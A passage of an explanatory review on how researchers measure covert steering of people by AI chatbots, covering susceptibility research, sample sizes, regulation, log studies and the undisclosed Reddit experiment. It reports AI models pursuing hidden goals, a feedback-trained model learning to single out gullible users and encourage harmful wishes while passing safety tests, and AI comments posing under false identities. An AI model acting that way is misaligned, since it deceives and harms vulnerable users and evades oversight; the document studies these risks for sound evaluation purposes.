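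Models did better when the researchers asked them directly for a prediction. Given the statement, the person's first rating and the full conversation, four models predicted the change in belief with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, and GPT-4o did best. Adding information about the person's age, personality and values made little difference to most of the models' predictions.

GPT-4o's predictions were only slightly more accurate than ignoring the conversations and predicting the average change for everybody. Its typical error was 20 points (the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight), while the error from predicting the average would have been about 22.

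The comparison with the detectors also isn't fair. The predicting models were given each person's first rating, which is informative by itself because someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up. A prediction from that rating alone would show how much the conversation adds. The transcripts also include the participants' replies, so a model may do well partly by detecting statements like "you've convinced me". Such predictions help with monitoring past conversations, but a developer couldn't use them to identify which replies will steer people before anyone has read them.

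### Whether to regulate tactics or outcomes

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between the harm a manipulative attempt does by undermining someone's reasoning (process harm) and the harm that follows if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off (outcome harm). A regulator could try to prevent either kind.

The case for regulating tactics is partly moral, since a chatbot that tries to frighten people into buying a supplement wrongs them even if they see through it. It is also practical, because developers control what a model writes much better than they control how people react, and an inspector can read transcripts before a product is released, without putting anyone at risk. This approach also gives more weight to small harms, since a tactic that harms each user only slightly may do a lot of damage across millions of them.

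However, the result of an inspection depends on which tactics are listed. The shopping assistant would pass one based on Google DeepMind's eight tactics because it made no threats or false promises and told no lies. A rule against appeals to fear could also wrongly flag a chatbot that tells a smoker the truth about lung cancer, since the borderline cases suggest that inspectors often can't reliably tell a warning from an exaggeration.

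Regulating outcomes avoids the need for a list of methods. It would cover selective facts and methods nobody has thought of yet, and it addresses people's main worry, which is ending up with worse beliefs or less money. But a regulator would need a comparison group and a standard for what counts as a bad outcome. Sabour and colleagues had such a standard because they designed the harmful options themselves, but none exists for views on a congestion charge. Results would also vary by subject, as they did between finance and health, and evidence of serious harm can come only from people the product has already harmed.

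Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies only if a model uses a forbidden technique and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It may therefore not cover a model that manipulates clumsily and fails, or one that steers people effectively with true but selective advice. Google DeepMind's internal policy puts more weight on outcomes. King describes an experimental threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, in ways that could lead to severe harm.

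Checks before release are better aimed at tactics, because inspectors can apply the same test to every new version of a model, but outcomes are a better basis for deciding that a product is dangerous enough to ban. For covert steering, a regulator could also require companies to disclose the model's goal. An inspector could check this by comparing the model's instructions with what its users see, without having to classify tactics or measure beliefs. Disclosure may help, since telling people the chatbot's goal roughly halved its effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. It would not help with a goal that a model had picked up in training, because that goal might not appear in its instructions.

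## Who is more easily steered, and how to sample for it

Suppose an assistant with a hidden goal raises support for the congestion charge by an average of 2 points out of 100, compared with a neutral assistant. Everyone may have moved by 2 points, which hardly matters to any of them. Or 5 per cent of people may have moved by 40 points and the rest not at all, in which case the assistant has turned some firm opponents into supporters. A company could truthfully describe either result as a small average effect.

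Researchers can tell the two cases apart more easily if they know who is likely to be among the 5 per cent. Psychologists have looked for such people in memory experiments for decades, and researchers have looked for them among chatbot users in a few recent studies.

### Memory, age and self-doubt

People who do well on mental tests tend to be somewhat harder to mislead about an event. Brassil, O'Mahony and Greene (2024), in *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?*, reviewed nine studies of adults, which reported 23 associations between a cognitive ability and the misinformation effect. In 21 of them, higher ability went with significantly less susceptibility. Eleven of the 23 came from one study of 436 people with an average age of about 20:

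| Ability | Correlation with susceptibility |
|---|---|
| Non-verbal intelligence (two tests) | −0.35 and −0.29 |
| Visual perception (two tests) | −0.29 and −0.23 |
| Telling tones apart | −0.23 |
| Recognising facial expressions | −0.19 |
| Short-term recall | −0.18 |
| Working memory | −0.17 |
| Recognising faces | −0.16 |
| Verbal intelligence | −0.13 |
| Short-term recognition | −0.12 |

These correlations are modest. The largest accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation between people, and the smallest for less than 2 per cent.

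The count of 21 out of 23 also makes the evidence look more uniform than it is. Nearly half of the associations come from the same people, and Brassil and colleagues had to leave out two studies that gave no figures for the association. Researchers may be tempted to omit such figures when they find nothing. The results for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, vary a good deal. Two small studies found correlations of −0.35 and −0.25. In a third, the correlation was −0.28 among 36 people who believed they had taken a drug that sharpens the mind, and 0.06 among 40 who believed their drug was inactive. The review counts the −0.28 as significant, but with only 36 people it would fail an ordinary two-sided test.

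An excellent memory doesn't guarantee protection either, since Brassil and colleagues describe people who can recall the details of their own lives with exceptional accuracy and still accept misinformation.

Age matters mainly at the extremes. A meta-analysis cited in the same review found that people over 65 are moderately more prone to the misinformation effect than younger adults, probably because they find it harder to work out where a detail came from. Gudjonsson and colleagues found no effect of age on suggestibility among 229 Italian-speaking adults, but the oldest was 57, so the two results are compatible. Children are usually more suggestible than adults, but they can be less suggestible when the false detail is something an adult would expect to see, because they have fewer expectations to fill the gaps with.

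People's doubts about their own memory also predict how they respond to questioning, but the relationship depends on the kind of doubt. In Gudjonsson and colleagues' study, a questionnaire about remembering things that never happened correlated with Yield and delayed suggestibility. A second questionnaire, about forgetting things, correlated only with Shift, at −0.21 (a low score means a low opinion of one's memory). An earlier study with the same forgetting questionnaire found no relationship with Yield or Shift, so the correlation with Shift needs repeating. People who recalled less of the story also yielded more.

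The largest difference between groups is for intellectual disability. Gilbert and colleagues found that people with an intellectual disability scored 1.11 standard deviations higher on Yield 1 than the comparison group. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, about 87 per cent of people with an intellectual disability would score above the comparison group's average. None of the correlations in the table is strong enough to separate people nearly that well.

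Susceptibility also changes from day to day. In *Sleep Deprivation and False Memories* (2014), Steven Frenda, Loftus and colleagues kept some participants awake for 24 hours. Those who were already short of sleep when they saw the event were easier to mislead, but losing sleep afterwards had no significant effect. Anxious people tend to score higher on Gudjonsson's scale, but misinformation experiments have not consistently found them easier to mislead. Researchers should therefore ask about sleep and mood on the day of the conversation, since a questionnaire from the week before could miss both.

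### Who gives way to a model

Some evidence suggests that experience with chatbots protects people. In the robbery study, Chan and colleagues found that participants less familiar with chatbots formed more false memories, as did those more familiar with AI in general and those more interested in crime. Age, gender, education and trust in the AI made no significant difference.

It is odd that the two kinds of familiarity have opposite effects. Chan and colleagues suggest that people who know AI in general may not know that chatbots make things up. Another possible explanation is that the two measures overlap. When two predictors are closely related, a statistical model can give them weights with opposite signs largely by chance. The researchers also preregistered a hypothesis about age, gender and education. They treat it as confirmed, although none of those three predicted anything and other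 factors did. The analysis tested 17 variables on 200 people, and the result for interest in crime would not remain significant after correcting for that many tests.

Like most studies of this kind, the published analysis shows who formed more false memories but does not compare how much the chatbot affected different kinds of people. People unfamiliar with chatbots might have made just as many mistakes on the paper form. To show that a trait makes people easier to steer, researchers have to find a wider gap between the covert and neutral arms among people who have the trait than among people who don't.

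Google DeepMind's comparison of countries has the same limitation. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In the policy and health tasks, Indian participants were more likely to sign up for something or give up money, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But Akbulut and colleagues combined everyone in each country, including people who read cards instead of talking to the model. Suppose 40 per cent of Indians donate after talking to the model and 30 per cent after reading the cards, while the British figures are 20 and 10 per cent. Talking to the model would then raise donation rates by ten percentage points in both countries, even though Indians donate more often. The policies, the funds and the size of the bonus also differed between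 countries.

In an older experiment, Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek (*Resistance Against Manipulative AI*, 2024) invited visitors at two events to play a quiz game with hints written by Llama 2, some of them deliberately wrong. Players followed 459 of 1,373 misleading hints, about a third. Some would have picked the wrong answer without any hint, so a third is an upper limit on the hints' effect. Players who had seen more truthful hints earlier in the game were worse at spotting a misleading one. Age, gender, education and expertise in AI had no significant effect. The experiment could easily have missed a real advantage for experts, though, because most players were at an event attended mainly by school pupils, and only 48 of the 314 games came from the machine-learning conference that supplied the experts.

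Experience also mattered in newer work, provided people could find out whether the advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with a model that always argued for the correct answer, always for a wrong one, or for each half of the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful model persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model still persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and the helpful one was no more persuasive. A shopper who never learns what filter B's cartridges cost also lacks that feedback, however often she has used the assistant.

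Participants high in need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, resisted best. Chan and colleagues found no such effect, perhaps because the tasks differed. Jones and colleagues asked about logic, probability and science, where someone who thinks harder can catch a bad argument. Chan and colleagues asked about details such as whether a robber had a tattoo, which participants could not work out by thinking harder.

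Trust in AI has been a poor predictor of who is more easily steered. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training. The exercise made participants less susceptible to persuasion by AI, but neither their trust in AI nor their AI literacy predicted the outcome (standardised coefficients of 0.04 and −0.04). *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that general trust in AI and experience with language models did not predict which participants reversed a judgement after a model argued against it. Participants were more likely to reverse a judgement if they had low confidence in it or found the question difficult. This fits Gudjonsson and Clark's model, in which uncertainty about the particular answer makes a person more open to suggestion.

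One reason for the weak results may be that there is more than one kind of trust. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who trusted the assistant's competence changed their minds more (0.20), while people who trusted it emotionally changed their minds less (−0.20). A single question about trust would combine the two kinds and might show no effect. But equal and opposite effects from two related measures should be treated with the same suspicion as Chan and colleagues' results for two kinds of familiarity. None of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) predicted persuasion in that study of trust.

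The personality profiles in PUPPET also added little to most models' predictions, but that shows only that those models could not use the profiles. A direct statistical analysis of the profiles might predict better.

### Why a trait score may predict little

Even a trait that matters can look useless if researchers measure it badly. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between people, with the rest coming from random error. Random errors in two measures are unrelated to each other, so they widen the spread of each measure without adding anything to what the two have in common. The correlation that researchers observe is therefore smaller than the true one:

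observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose suggestibility and belief change have a true correlation of 0.30. If researchers use a Yield 1 score with a reliability of 0.43, as in the German online version, and a measure of belief change with a reliability of 0.70, they will observe a correlation of about 0.30 × √(0.43 × 0.70), or 0.16. An experiment needs about 85 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, but nearly 300 for one of 0.16. Even a perfect true correlation would appear as only 0.55 with these measures.

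A reliability of 0.70 may be generous for belief change. The change is one rating minus another, so it contains the errors of both, while much of what is stable about the person cancels out. If the two ratings have the same spread and the same reliability, then:

reliability of the change = (reliability of a rating − correlation between the ratings) / (1 − correlation between the ratings)

If two ratings each have a reliability of 0.85 and correlate at 0.75, their change score has a reliability of only 0.40. A true correlation of 0.30 would then appear as about 0.12, and researchers would need about 500 people to detect it.

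The same formula, used in reverse, suggests that the correlations in Brassil and colleagues' review are somewhat too weak. The strongest, −0.35, was between an intelligence test with a reliability of 0.75 and a pair of misinformation tests with a combined reliability of about 0.76. Dividing −0.35 by √(0.75 × 0.76) gives about −0.46. However, the correction enlarges sampling error by the same factor, so it doesn't make a small study's result any more certain. It also doesn't help when researchers have measured the wrong thing. The two misinformation tests in that study correlated with each other at only 0.58, although both used slides followed by a misleading account. Neither test is likely to be a good predictor of how someone will respond to an hour of selective advice on pensions.

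### Finding a small susceptible group

Counting the people who moved a long way is no substitute for measuring traits, because ratings can move that far for reasons other than steering. In PUPPET, Shen and colleagues found that belief change had a standard deviation of about 22 points and a median near zero. In a bell curve with that spread centred on zero, 13 per cent of people would rise by at least 25 points. A participant who went from 40 to 65 may have been steered, but may equally have heard a good argument or placed the slider carelessly the first time. Part of the spread presumably comes from the hidden goals, but nobody can tell which part from one person's two ratings.

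Researchers can compare the whole distribution of changes in the covert arm with that in the neutral arm. In the table, changes in the neutral arm follow a bell curve with PUPPET's spread, and the hidden goal adds either 2 points for everyone or 40 points for 5 per cent of people.

| Change toward the goal | Neutral arm | Everyone moves by 2 | 5% move by 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 2 | 2 |
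| Standard deviation | 22 | 22 | 24 |
| People who rise by 40 or more | 3.5% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| People who rise by 60 or more | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

The last two columns differ mainly in the largest increases. The median does little to distinguish them, since it rises by 2 points in one case and about 1.3 in the other. But even without steering, most of the people who rise by 40 points or more in the last column would have done so, so researchers can estimate how many people the model steered but cannot identify which ones.

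Detecting either effect takes a large experiment. An 80 per cent chance of finding the 2-point difference in averages requires about 1,900 people in each arm. If the effect is confined to 5 per cent of people, comparing the shares who rise by 40 points or more would take about 1,300 in each arm, so testing for large shifts can be more efficient. Researchers need to choose the cut-off before they see the data, because otherwise they could try several and report the one that worked. They also have to allow for the ends of the scale, because someone who starts at 80 cannot rise by 40 points, and a sample full of people who already support the charge could hide the susceptible ones.

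To identify susceptible individuals, researchers would have to test each person several times. A participant might discuss sixteen topics over some weeks, eight with a neutral assistant and eight with one that has a hidden goal, in random order. If the standard deviation is 22 points per conversation, the difference between a person's two averages would have a standard error of 11 points, compared with 31 points after one conversation of each kind. Someone whom the hidden goal typically moves by 40 points would then stand out. The drawbacks are that some participants will work out what is going on before the last topic, and that the researchers cannot reveal the goals until the end.

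Researchers who compare groups should name the groups in advance. If a hidden goal affects everyone equally and researchers test 20 unrelated ways of dividing the sample, they have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference by chance. Two or three divisions chosen for a reason, such as age over 65 or low confidence in one's first answer, are more convincing than a long list.

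Comparing groups also takes far more people than measuring an average effect. Researchers have to estimate the effect of the hidden goal in each group, using only part of the sample for each estimate, and then subtract one estimate from the other. For two groups of equal size, the standard error of this difference, called an interaction, is twice that of the overall effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so estimating the interaction as precisely as the overall effect takes four times as many people.

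In the earlier invented congestion-charge study, with a standard deviation of 20, about 160 people in two arms were enough to detect an overall effect of 9 points. Detecting a 9-point difference between the effects on older and younger people would take about 620 people, and detecting a difference half that size would take almost 2,500. If the group of interest makes up only 5 per cent of the sample, even the 9-point difference requires about 3,300. Recruiting equal numbers from both groups requires far fewer people, and researchers can weight the results afterwards if they also want an average for the whole population.

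### Models that single people out

So far we have considered models that treat everyone alike, with people differing only in how they respond. A model might also learn to steer only the people who respond to steering. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how this can happen without anyone intending it.

Researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small model by today's standards, to win approval from users played by other language models. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist. Some users gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged a harmful wish, such as taking drugs, and their backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. Other users approved only of sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were in the first group, the model learned to recognise them and encourage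 their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and sometimes scored better. Adding safety examples to the training did little to change the behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led the trained models to learn subtler forms of manipulation.

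The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such feedback, not how many real people it would harm. The clues to vulnerability were also fairly obvious, because the researchers had another model write them into each user's background. But real users often mention that they are lonely, in debt or recently bereaved, and a model can pick up on this without a questionnaire.

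An ordinary experiment would be unlikely to detect such a model. A random sample of 50 people has a 36 per cent chance of containing nobody from a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population. If the model moved that group by 40 points and left everyone else alone, the average would rise by 0.8 points, and detecting that rise with PUPPET's spread would take about 12,000 people in each arm. Testers would do better to send the model the same request many times, changing only the details that hint at vulnerability, and compare the replies. This shows whether the model singles people out, but testing whether it succeeds in steering them still requires people from the group.

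### Recruiting the people most at risk

Most experiments on steering recruit through websites where people do small tasks for pay. These samples vary more in age and occupation than a class of students, but they leave out many of the people who earlier research suggests are most susceptible. In PUPPET, participants were 42 years old on average, and 72 per cent used AI frequently or daily. If Chan and colleagues are right that unfamiliarity with chatbots makes people easier to mislead, such a sample will understate the risk to newcomers. People who struggle to read, have dementia or rarely use a computer will seldom be on these websites.

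Excluding participants can also remove people who are easily steered. Chan and colleagues excluded 39 people who failed attention checks, and Jones and colleagues excluded 14 of their first 140 participants for the same reason. Gudjonsson and colleagues excluded anyone who reported an intellectual disability or whose recall of the story was unusually poor. These rules are reasonable, since careless answers are useless and people who cannot follow the questions cannot be scored fairly. But a tired or confused person may fail an attention check and also be easy to steer. Researchers should at least report how many people each rule removed. They could also apply the checks before assigning anyone to an arm, and run a simpler version of the study for people who fail.

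To get a more representative sample, researchers can recruit older people through clubs and libraries, and people with intellectual disabilities through the organisations that support them. Some participants will need larger type, shorter sentences or someone to type for them. The helper must not know which arm the participant is in, and participants in the neutral arm must get the same help. Otherwise, the researchers may measure the helper's influence.

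A serious objection to recruiting the people who are easiest to steer is that they may also be the least able to refuse an invitation, notice during the conversation that something is wrong, or shake off a false belief afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues left vulnerable groups to future work, and Shen and colleagues kept to everyday topics and avoided extreme or illegal harms. But vulnerable people can still use the products when experiments exclude them, and then nobody measures what happens to them. The ban in Article 5 of the EU AI Act also covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, and a regulator can hardly enforce that part with evidence only from people who aren't vulnerable.

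The best approach is to choose beliefs that would do participants no harm if the steering succeeded. Being convinced by a chatbot that a robber in a video had a tattoo is harmless, but a false belief about medication could be dangerous even if it lasted only an afternoon. For studies of advice, researchers can use invented products that nobody can buy. They can also give the model a goal that would benefit the participant, as in PUPPET's benign conditions. If a model with a hidden goal can steer someone toward taking a daily walk, it can probably steer that person in other directions too, although the experiment would not prove it.

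Consent should involve more than ticking a box. Researchers can tell all participants beforehand that the assistant may have an aim that will be revealed only at the end, then ask them to explain this back in their own words. The warning will make some people suspicious, but every arm receives it, so the comparison remains fair. Where someone else has legal authority to consent, the participant should still agree personally and be able to stop without giving a reason. A supporter who knows the participant well may notice distress that a researcher would miss.

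The debriefing also has to suit the participants. People who have trouble remembering where they learned something may keep the false claim and forget the correction, so one explanation on the day of the study is not enough. Researchers should check the belief some days later and correct it again if necessary. They should begin with a handful of people and go on to a larger group only if the corrections hold.

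## How far laboratory results carry over to ordinary use

Ecological validity is the extent to which a test resembles the situations people apply its results to. Steering experiments differ from ordinary use in several ways, and most of these differences could make the effect in ordinary use either larger or smaller than the measured one. For example, someone paid to discuss a congestion charge with a chatbot for ten minutes did not choose the topic, has never used that chatbot before and will probably never use it again, while the shopper with the water filters may have used the same assistant every day for a year.

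| Difference | Why steering might be stronger in ordinary use | Why it might be weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Worried people may lean on the assistant | People check decisions that could cost them a lot |
| Self-chosen topics | People ask about things they are unsure of | They may already hold firm views on what interests them |
| Prior trust | Months of good answers build confidence | Past mistakes teach people to be careful |
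| Length of the relationship | Small nudges can add up | Users have more chances to notice a pattern |
| Competing sources | A private conversation has no opponent in it | Friends, reviews and news reports give the other side |
| Suspicion | Nobody is looking for the purpose of a study | Participants may assume that researchers have vetted the chatbot |
| Age of the model | Newer models may persuade better | Newer models may refuse more hidden goals |

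Eyewitness researchers faced the same problem long before chatbots existed. A film of a car crash is fairly neutral for a student earning course credit, whereas people who see a real crime are often frightened. Several psychologists have therefore tried to mislead people about things that really happened to them.

### Misleading people about real events

In 1986, John Yuille and Judith Cutshall published a study of witnesses to a shooting in Vancouver, in which a thief robbed a gun shop, shot the owner and died in the gunfire that followed. Police interviewed 21 witnesses, and 13 of them agreed to talk to the researchers four or five months later. The researchers asked half of them whether they had seen "the" broken headlight on the getaway car, and the other half whether they had seen "a" broken headlight. They asked about a yellow panel in the same way. The car had no broken headlight,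 and the panel was blue. Ten of the 13 said that these details were absent or that they had not noticed them, according to InThinking's teaching page *Yuille & Cutshall (1986)*.

The sample is too small for this result to contradict Loftus and Palmer, though people often cite it against them. If the other three of the 13 witnesses were misled, the rate is 23 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 50. According to InThinking, 32 per cent of Loftus and Palmer's students who read "smashed" reported broken glass, which is not significantly different. Comparing "the" with "a" would leave only six or seven witnesses in each group. Another eight witnesses declined to take part, and they may have been the ones who remembered least.

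The Vancouver study also recorded how witnesses answered the misleading question itself, whereas Loftus and Palmer tested their students a week after the loaded question, when it was harder to remember where an idea had come from.

Odinot, Wolters and van Koppen (2008) had better records for *Eyewitness memory of a supermarket robbery*. They interviewed 14 employees three months after an armed robbery in the Dutch town of Gorinchem and checked 1,485 remembered details against security footage. The employees got 84 per cent right, close to the 79 to 85 per cent in Vancouver and the roughly 80 per cent that two of the same researchers had found in a laboratory experiment. Laboratory results had therefore been a good guide to the general accuracy of memory.

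Five weeks after the Gorinchem robbery, a television programme showed a partly inaccurate reconstruction, which 11 of the 14 employees watched. It showed the cashier crouching inside the office, although she had stood outside. The two witnesses who mentioned seeing her both remembered this correctly. Odinot and colleagues conclude that a staged reconstruction does not easily alter the memory of an important event, but two witnesses are very few. Viewers also knew they were watching actors, so they had an obvious reason to trust their own memories more.

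*Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory* (Lommen, Engelhard and van den Hout, 2013) reports a study of Dutch soldiers who had spent four months in Afghanistan. Two months after the soldiers came home, an interviewer described an invented, harmless missile attack on their base on New Year's Eve, including the sound of the explosion, and asked whether they had experienced it. The researchers excluded eight soldiers who said they remembered it. Of the 213 others who stayed in the study, 55 (26 per cent) reported the attack on a questionnaire seven months later.

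Some of the soldiers might have reported the invented event even without the interviewer's story. There was no control group, and reports of other stressful events also rose between the two occasions, by 10 per cent on average. Subtracting this rise would leave about 16 points attributable to the suggestion. This estimate is rough, because soldiers can belatedly remember a real event but not an invented one. The outcome was also a single questionnaire item, which some soldiers may have misread.

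Morgan, Southwick and colleagues (2013), in *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events*, did have a control group. Their 861 participants were American military personnel on a survival course, which included a mock prison camp and a half-hour interrogation with slaps and punches. The researchers tried to mislead them in three ways:

| False detail | Method | Controls | Misled |
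|---|---|---|---|
| The interrogator wore glasses | Leading question | 2.5% | 20% |
| The interrogator had a weapon | Leading question | 3% | 27% |
| The room had a telephone | Leading question | 10% | 98% |
| Another man was the interrogator | Photograph | 8% | 76% |
| Guards at a group lecture had weapons | Altered video, unfamiliar staff | 5% | 11% |
| Guards at a group lecture had weapons | Altered video, familiar staff | 5% | 51% |

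The 98 per cent figure for the telephone is the least informative, because the questionnaire told people to "describe the telephone in the interrogation room" and the researchers counted the answers to that same question. Many people may simply have done as they were told. The photograph result is stronger evidence. An hour after the interrogation, a researcher showed each prisoner a picture of a stranger while asking questions such as whether "your interrogator" had provided a blanket. A day and a half later, 65 of 85 people picked the stranger out of nine photographs without being pressed to. But Morgan and colleagues did not have time to test whether people remembered the false details or only believed them.

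The Vancouver witnesses, the soldiers and the prisoners had all lived through a real event, so realism cannot explain why the Vancouver witnesses seemed so much harder to mislead. The suggestions were very different. The Vancouver witnesses heard one small word about a car, and the prisoners saw a face or a film. The soldiers heard a short false story about an attack that fitted with their deployment, and then had seven months to forget who had told it. Soldiers who had been through more stressful events were more likely to report the attack, perhaps because it seemed more plausible to them. Yuille and Cutshall had only 13 witnesses, so they could also have missed an effect as large as the one in the soldiers.

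Morgan's study cannot show whether stress caused its high figures, because everyone in it, including the controls, was under stress. The effect of stress seems to depend on when it occurs. *Stress reduces the incorporation of misinformation into an established memory* reports that people who had a stressful experience just before encountering false information accepted less of it than people who had not. Loftus and colleagues describe a similar pattern with alcohol. People who were drunk during an event are usually easier to mislead about it later, while people who drink afterwards, around the time of the misinformation, can be harder to mislead because they take less of it in. An experiment that makes people anxious just before they talk to a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to how easily a chatbot could mislead patients who were anxious when a doctor explained their diagnosis.

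People who watched the altered videos accepted the weapons more readily when familiar staff carried them than when strangers did. Morgan and colleagues suggest that this was because the staff had authority. If so, an assistant that someone has come to trust over a year of use could mislead them more easily than one they have just started using. But the film with strangers may also have looked like a film of some other lecture, which would have given people no reason to change their memories of their own.

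In a chatbot test, copying a real product's look is probably less important than matching how strongly it suggests ideas, how much its users trust it, and how much time they have to forget where an idea came from.

### Reading real conversations

Researchers can avoid the artificial setting by studying conversations that people have already had. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, language models read the conversations and rated them for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to the assistant, or let it make personal decisions.

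A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these, the assistant might confirm a user's belief that their family and colleagues were conspiring against them. At a hundred million conversations a day, this rate would mean 76,000 such conversations. Rates of risk also varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

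In some conversations, the harm seemed to have already happened. About one in 2,100 conversations contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief, such as acting on it, and about one in 5,600 contained signs that the user had acted in a way that did not fit their own values. Some people regretted sending messages Claude had written for them. These rates are probably underestimates, since users who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

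The ratings are approximate. More than 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating, but there were only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A model that rated a conversation moderate when a person rated it mild would still count as agreeing, even though the line between those two levels decides whether the conversation is included in the 8 per cent.

Logs have no comparison group, which is the greater difficulty. Someone who tells Claude that the neighbours are spying on them may have believed it just as firmly beforehand, and might have found encouragement on a web forum if Claude had refused. Sharma and colleagues found that users often sought out the distorted picture and built on it. Comparing periods does not solve the problem, because the users may differ between periods. In conversations that users had sent feedback on, moderate and severe risks became more common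 after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released new models. But different people may also have started sending feedback, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the change to any model.

Hidden goals are even harder to find in logs, because a rater who did not know the retailer's instructions would see nothing wrong with the water-filter conversation. User satisfaction doesn't help either, since people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk.

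Researchers can use logs to decide where experiments are needed. Invented supplements and e-books are convenient to study, but the highest rates of risk in the logs were in conversations about people's private lives.

### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

A field experiment uses random assignment in a real setting. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that makes them reconsider.

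The draft *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes three kinds of AI comment, assigned to posts at random. Generic comments drew only on the post. Personalised ones also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. Generic comments won a delta 17 per cent of the time, personalised ones 18 per cent and the third kind 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for comments by human users.

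Random assignment supports the comparisons among the three kinds of AI comment, which showed no clear benefit from guessing personal details. The comparison with humans is weaker because the researchers did not assign posts to human writers. Their software also drafted 16 replies to each post and published only the winner of a knockout contest, whereas the human figure included every direct reply, regardless of quality. The personalised comments still ranked in the top 1 per cent in a fairer comparison with individual regular users.

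Another weakness is that the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted. They commented on 1,061 posts but kept only 478. If the three groups were about the same size, roughly 70 comments won a delta, which is 15 per cent of the posts they kept but under 7 per cent of all 1,061. The human figure might also fall if researchers counted deleted posts, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* criticises the study for not controlling for deletions or for bots and trolls among the other users.

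The experiment also didn't test covert steering toward a hidden goal, because the comments argued openly against the poster's view on a forum where members ask for counterarguments. The researchers hid that an AI had written the comments, some of which claimed a false identity. A delta doesn't show how far someone's opinion moved or whether the change lasted. The draft reports that no user raised the possibility of AI, but the researchers didn't ask users whether they suspected it.

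When the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, most of the criticism was about consent. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The university formally warned the lead researcher, but it also defended the project's value, called the risks minimal and declined to block publication. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the researchers decided not to publish after Reddit threatened legal action.

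The researchers' argument that consent was not feasible is unconvincing. Telling people which comments came from an AI would have spoiled the experiment, but the researchers could have asked the moderators for permission. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum gladly helps researchers who approach it first. Members could then have signed up for a study in which some replies over the next few months might not be what they seemed. The volunteers would have been warier and less typical than the forum as a whole, but the researchers would have known whom to debrief. In the actual experiment, anyone could read the false life stories, and the researchers had no way to correct them for every reader.

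### Studies that last for weeks

An experiment lasting several weeks can include repetition and growing trust while keeping consent and a comparison group. Volunteers might spend six weeks using an assistant for their own purposes, after agreeing that it may have an undisclosed aim. For a randomly chosen half of them, the assistant would favour one kind of home heating whenever the subject came up. The researchers would ask about heating only at the start and the end, among many other questions, because asking every week would reveal which topic was being studied.

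Participants drop out of such studies, and dropout distorts the results most when it differs between arms. Suppose the hidden goal shifts the opinions of 100 of the 200 people in the covert arm by 10 points and leaves the other 100 unchanged, for an average shift of 5. If 20 of the people who shifted drop out, along with 60 of those who did not (perhaps because the sales talk annoyed them), the average among the remaining 120 is 6.7, which overstates the effect by a third.

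Researchers can at least calculate how much participants who drop out could change a result. In the study of soldiers, 26 of the 247 who heard about the missile attack did not complete the final questionnaire. If the eight who immediately claimed to remember the attack are excluded, the rate of false reports would have been 23 per cent if none of the missing soldiers had reported it and 34 per cent if all of them had. The observed rate of 26 per cent is therefore a fairly reliable estimate for the soldiers who began the study. In a study that lost half its participants, such a range would be too wide to be useful.

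Researchers also have less control in long studies, because participants read the news, ask their friends and use other chatbots. This makes the study more realistic but the effect of the goal harder to detect. The model's supplier may also replace it during the study, so researchers need a fixed version or a record of which version each person used.

### Deception, consent and correction

Asking participants to consent to a study without knowing its aim, then revealing the aim at the end, limits what researchers can test. They need to be able to reach every participant afterwards, which rules out most experiments on anonymous strangers, and they should plant only beliefs they can correct.

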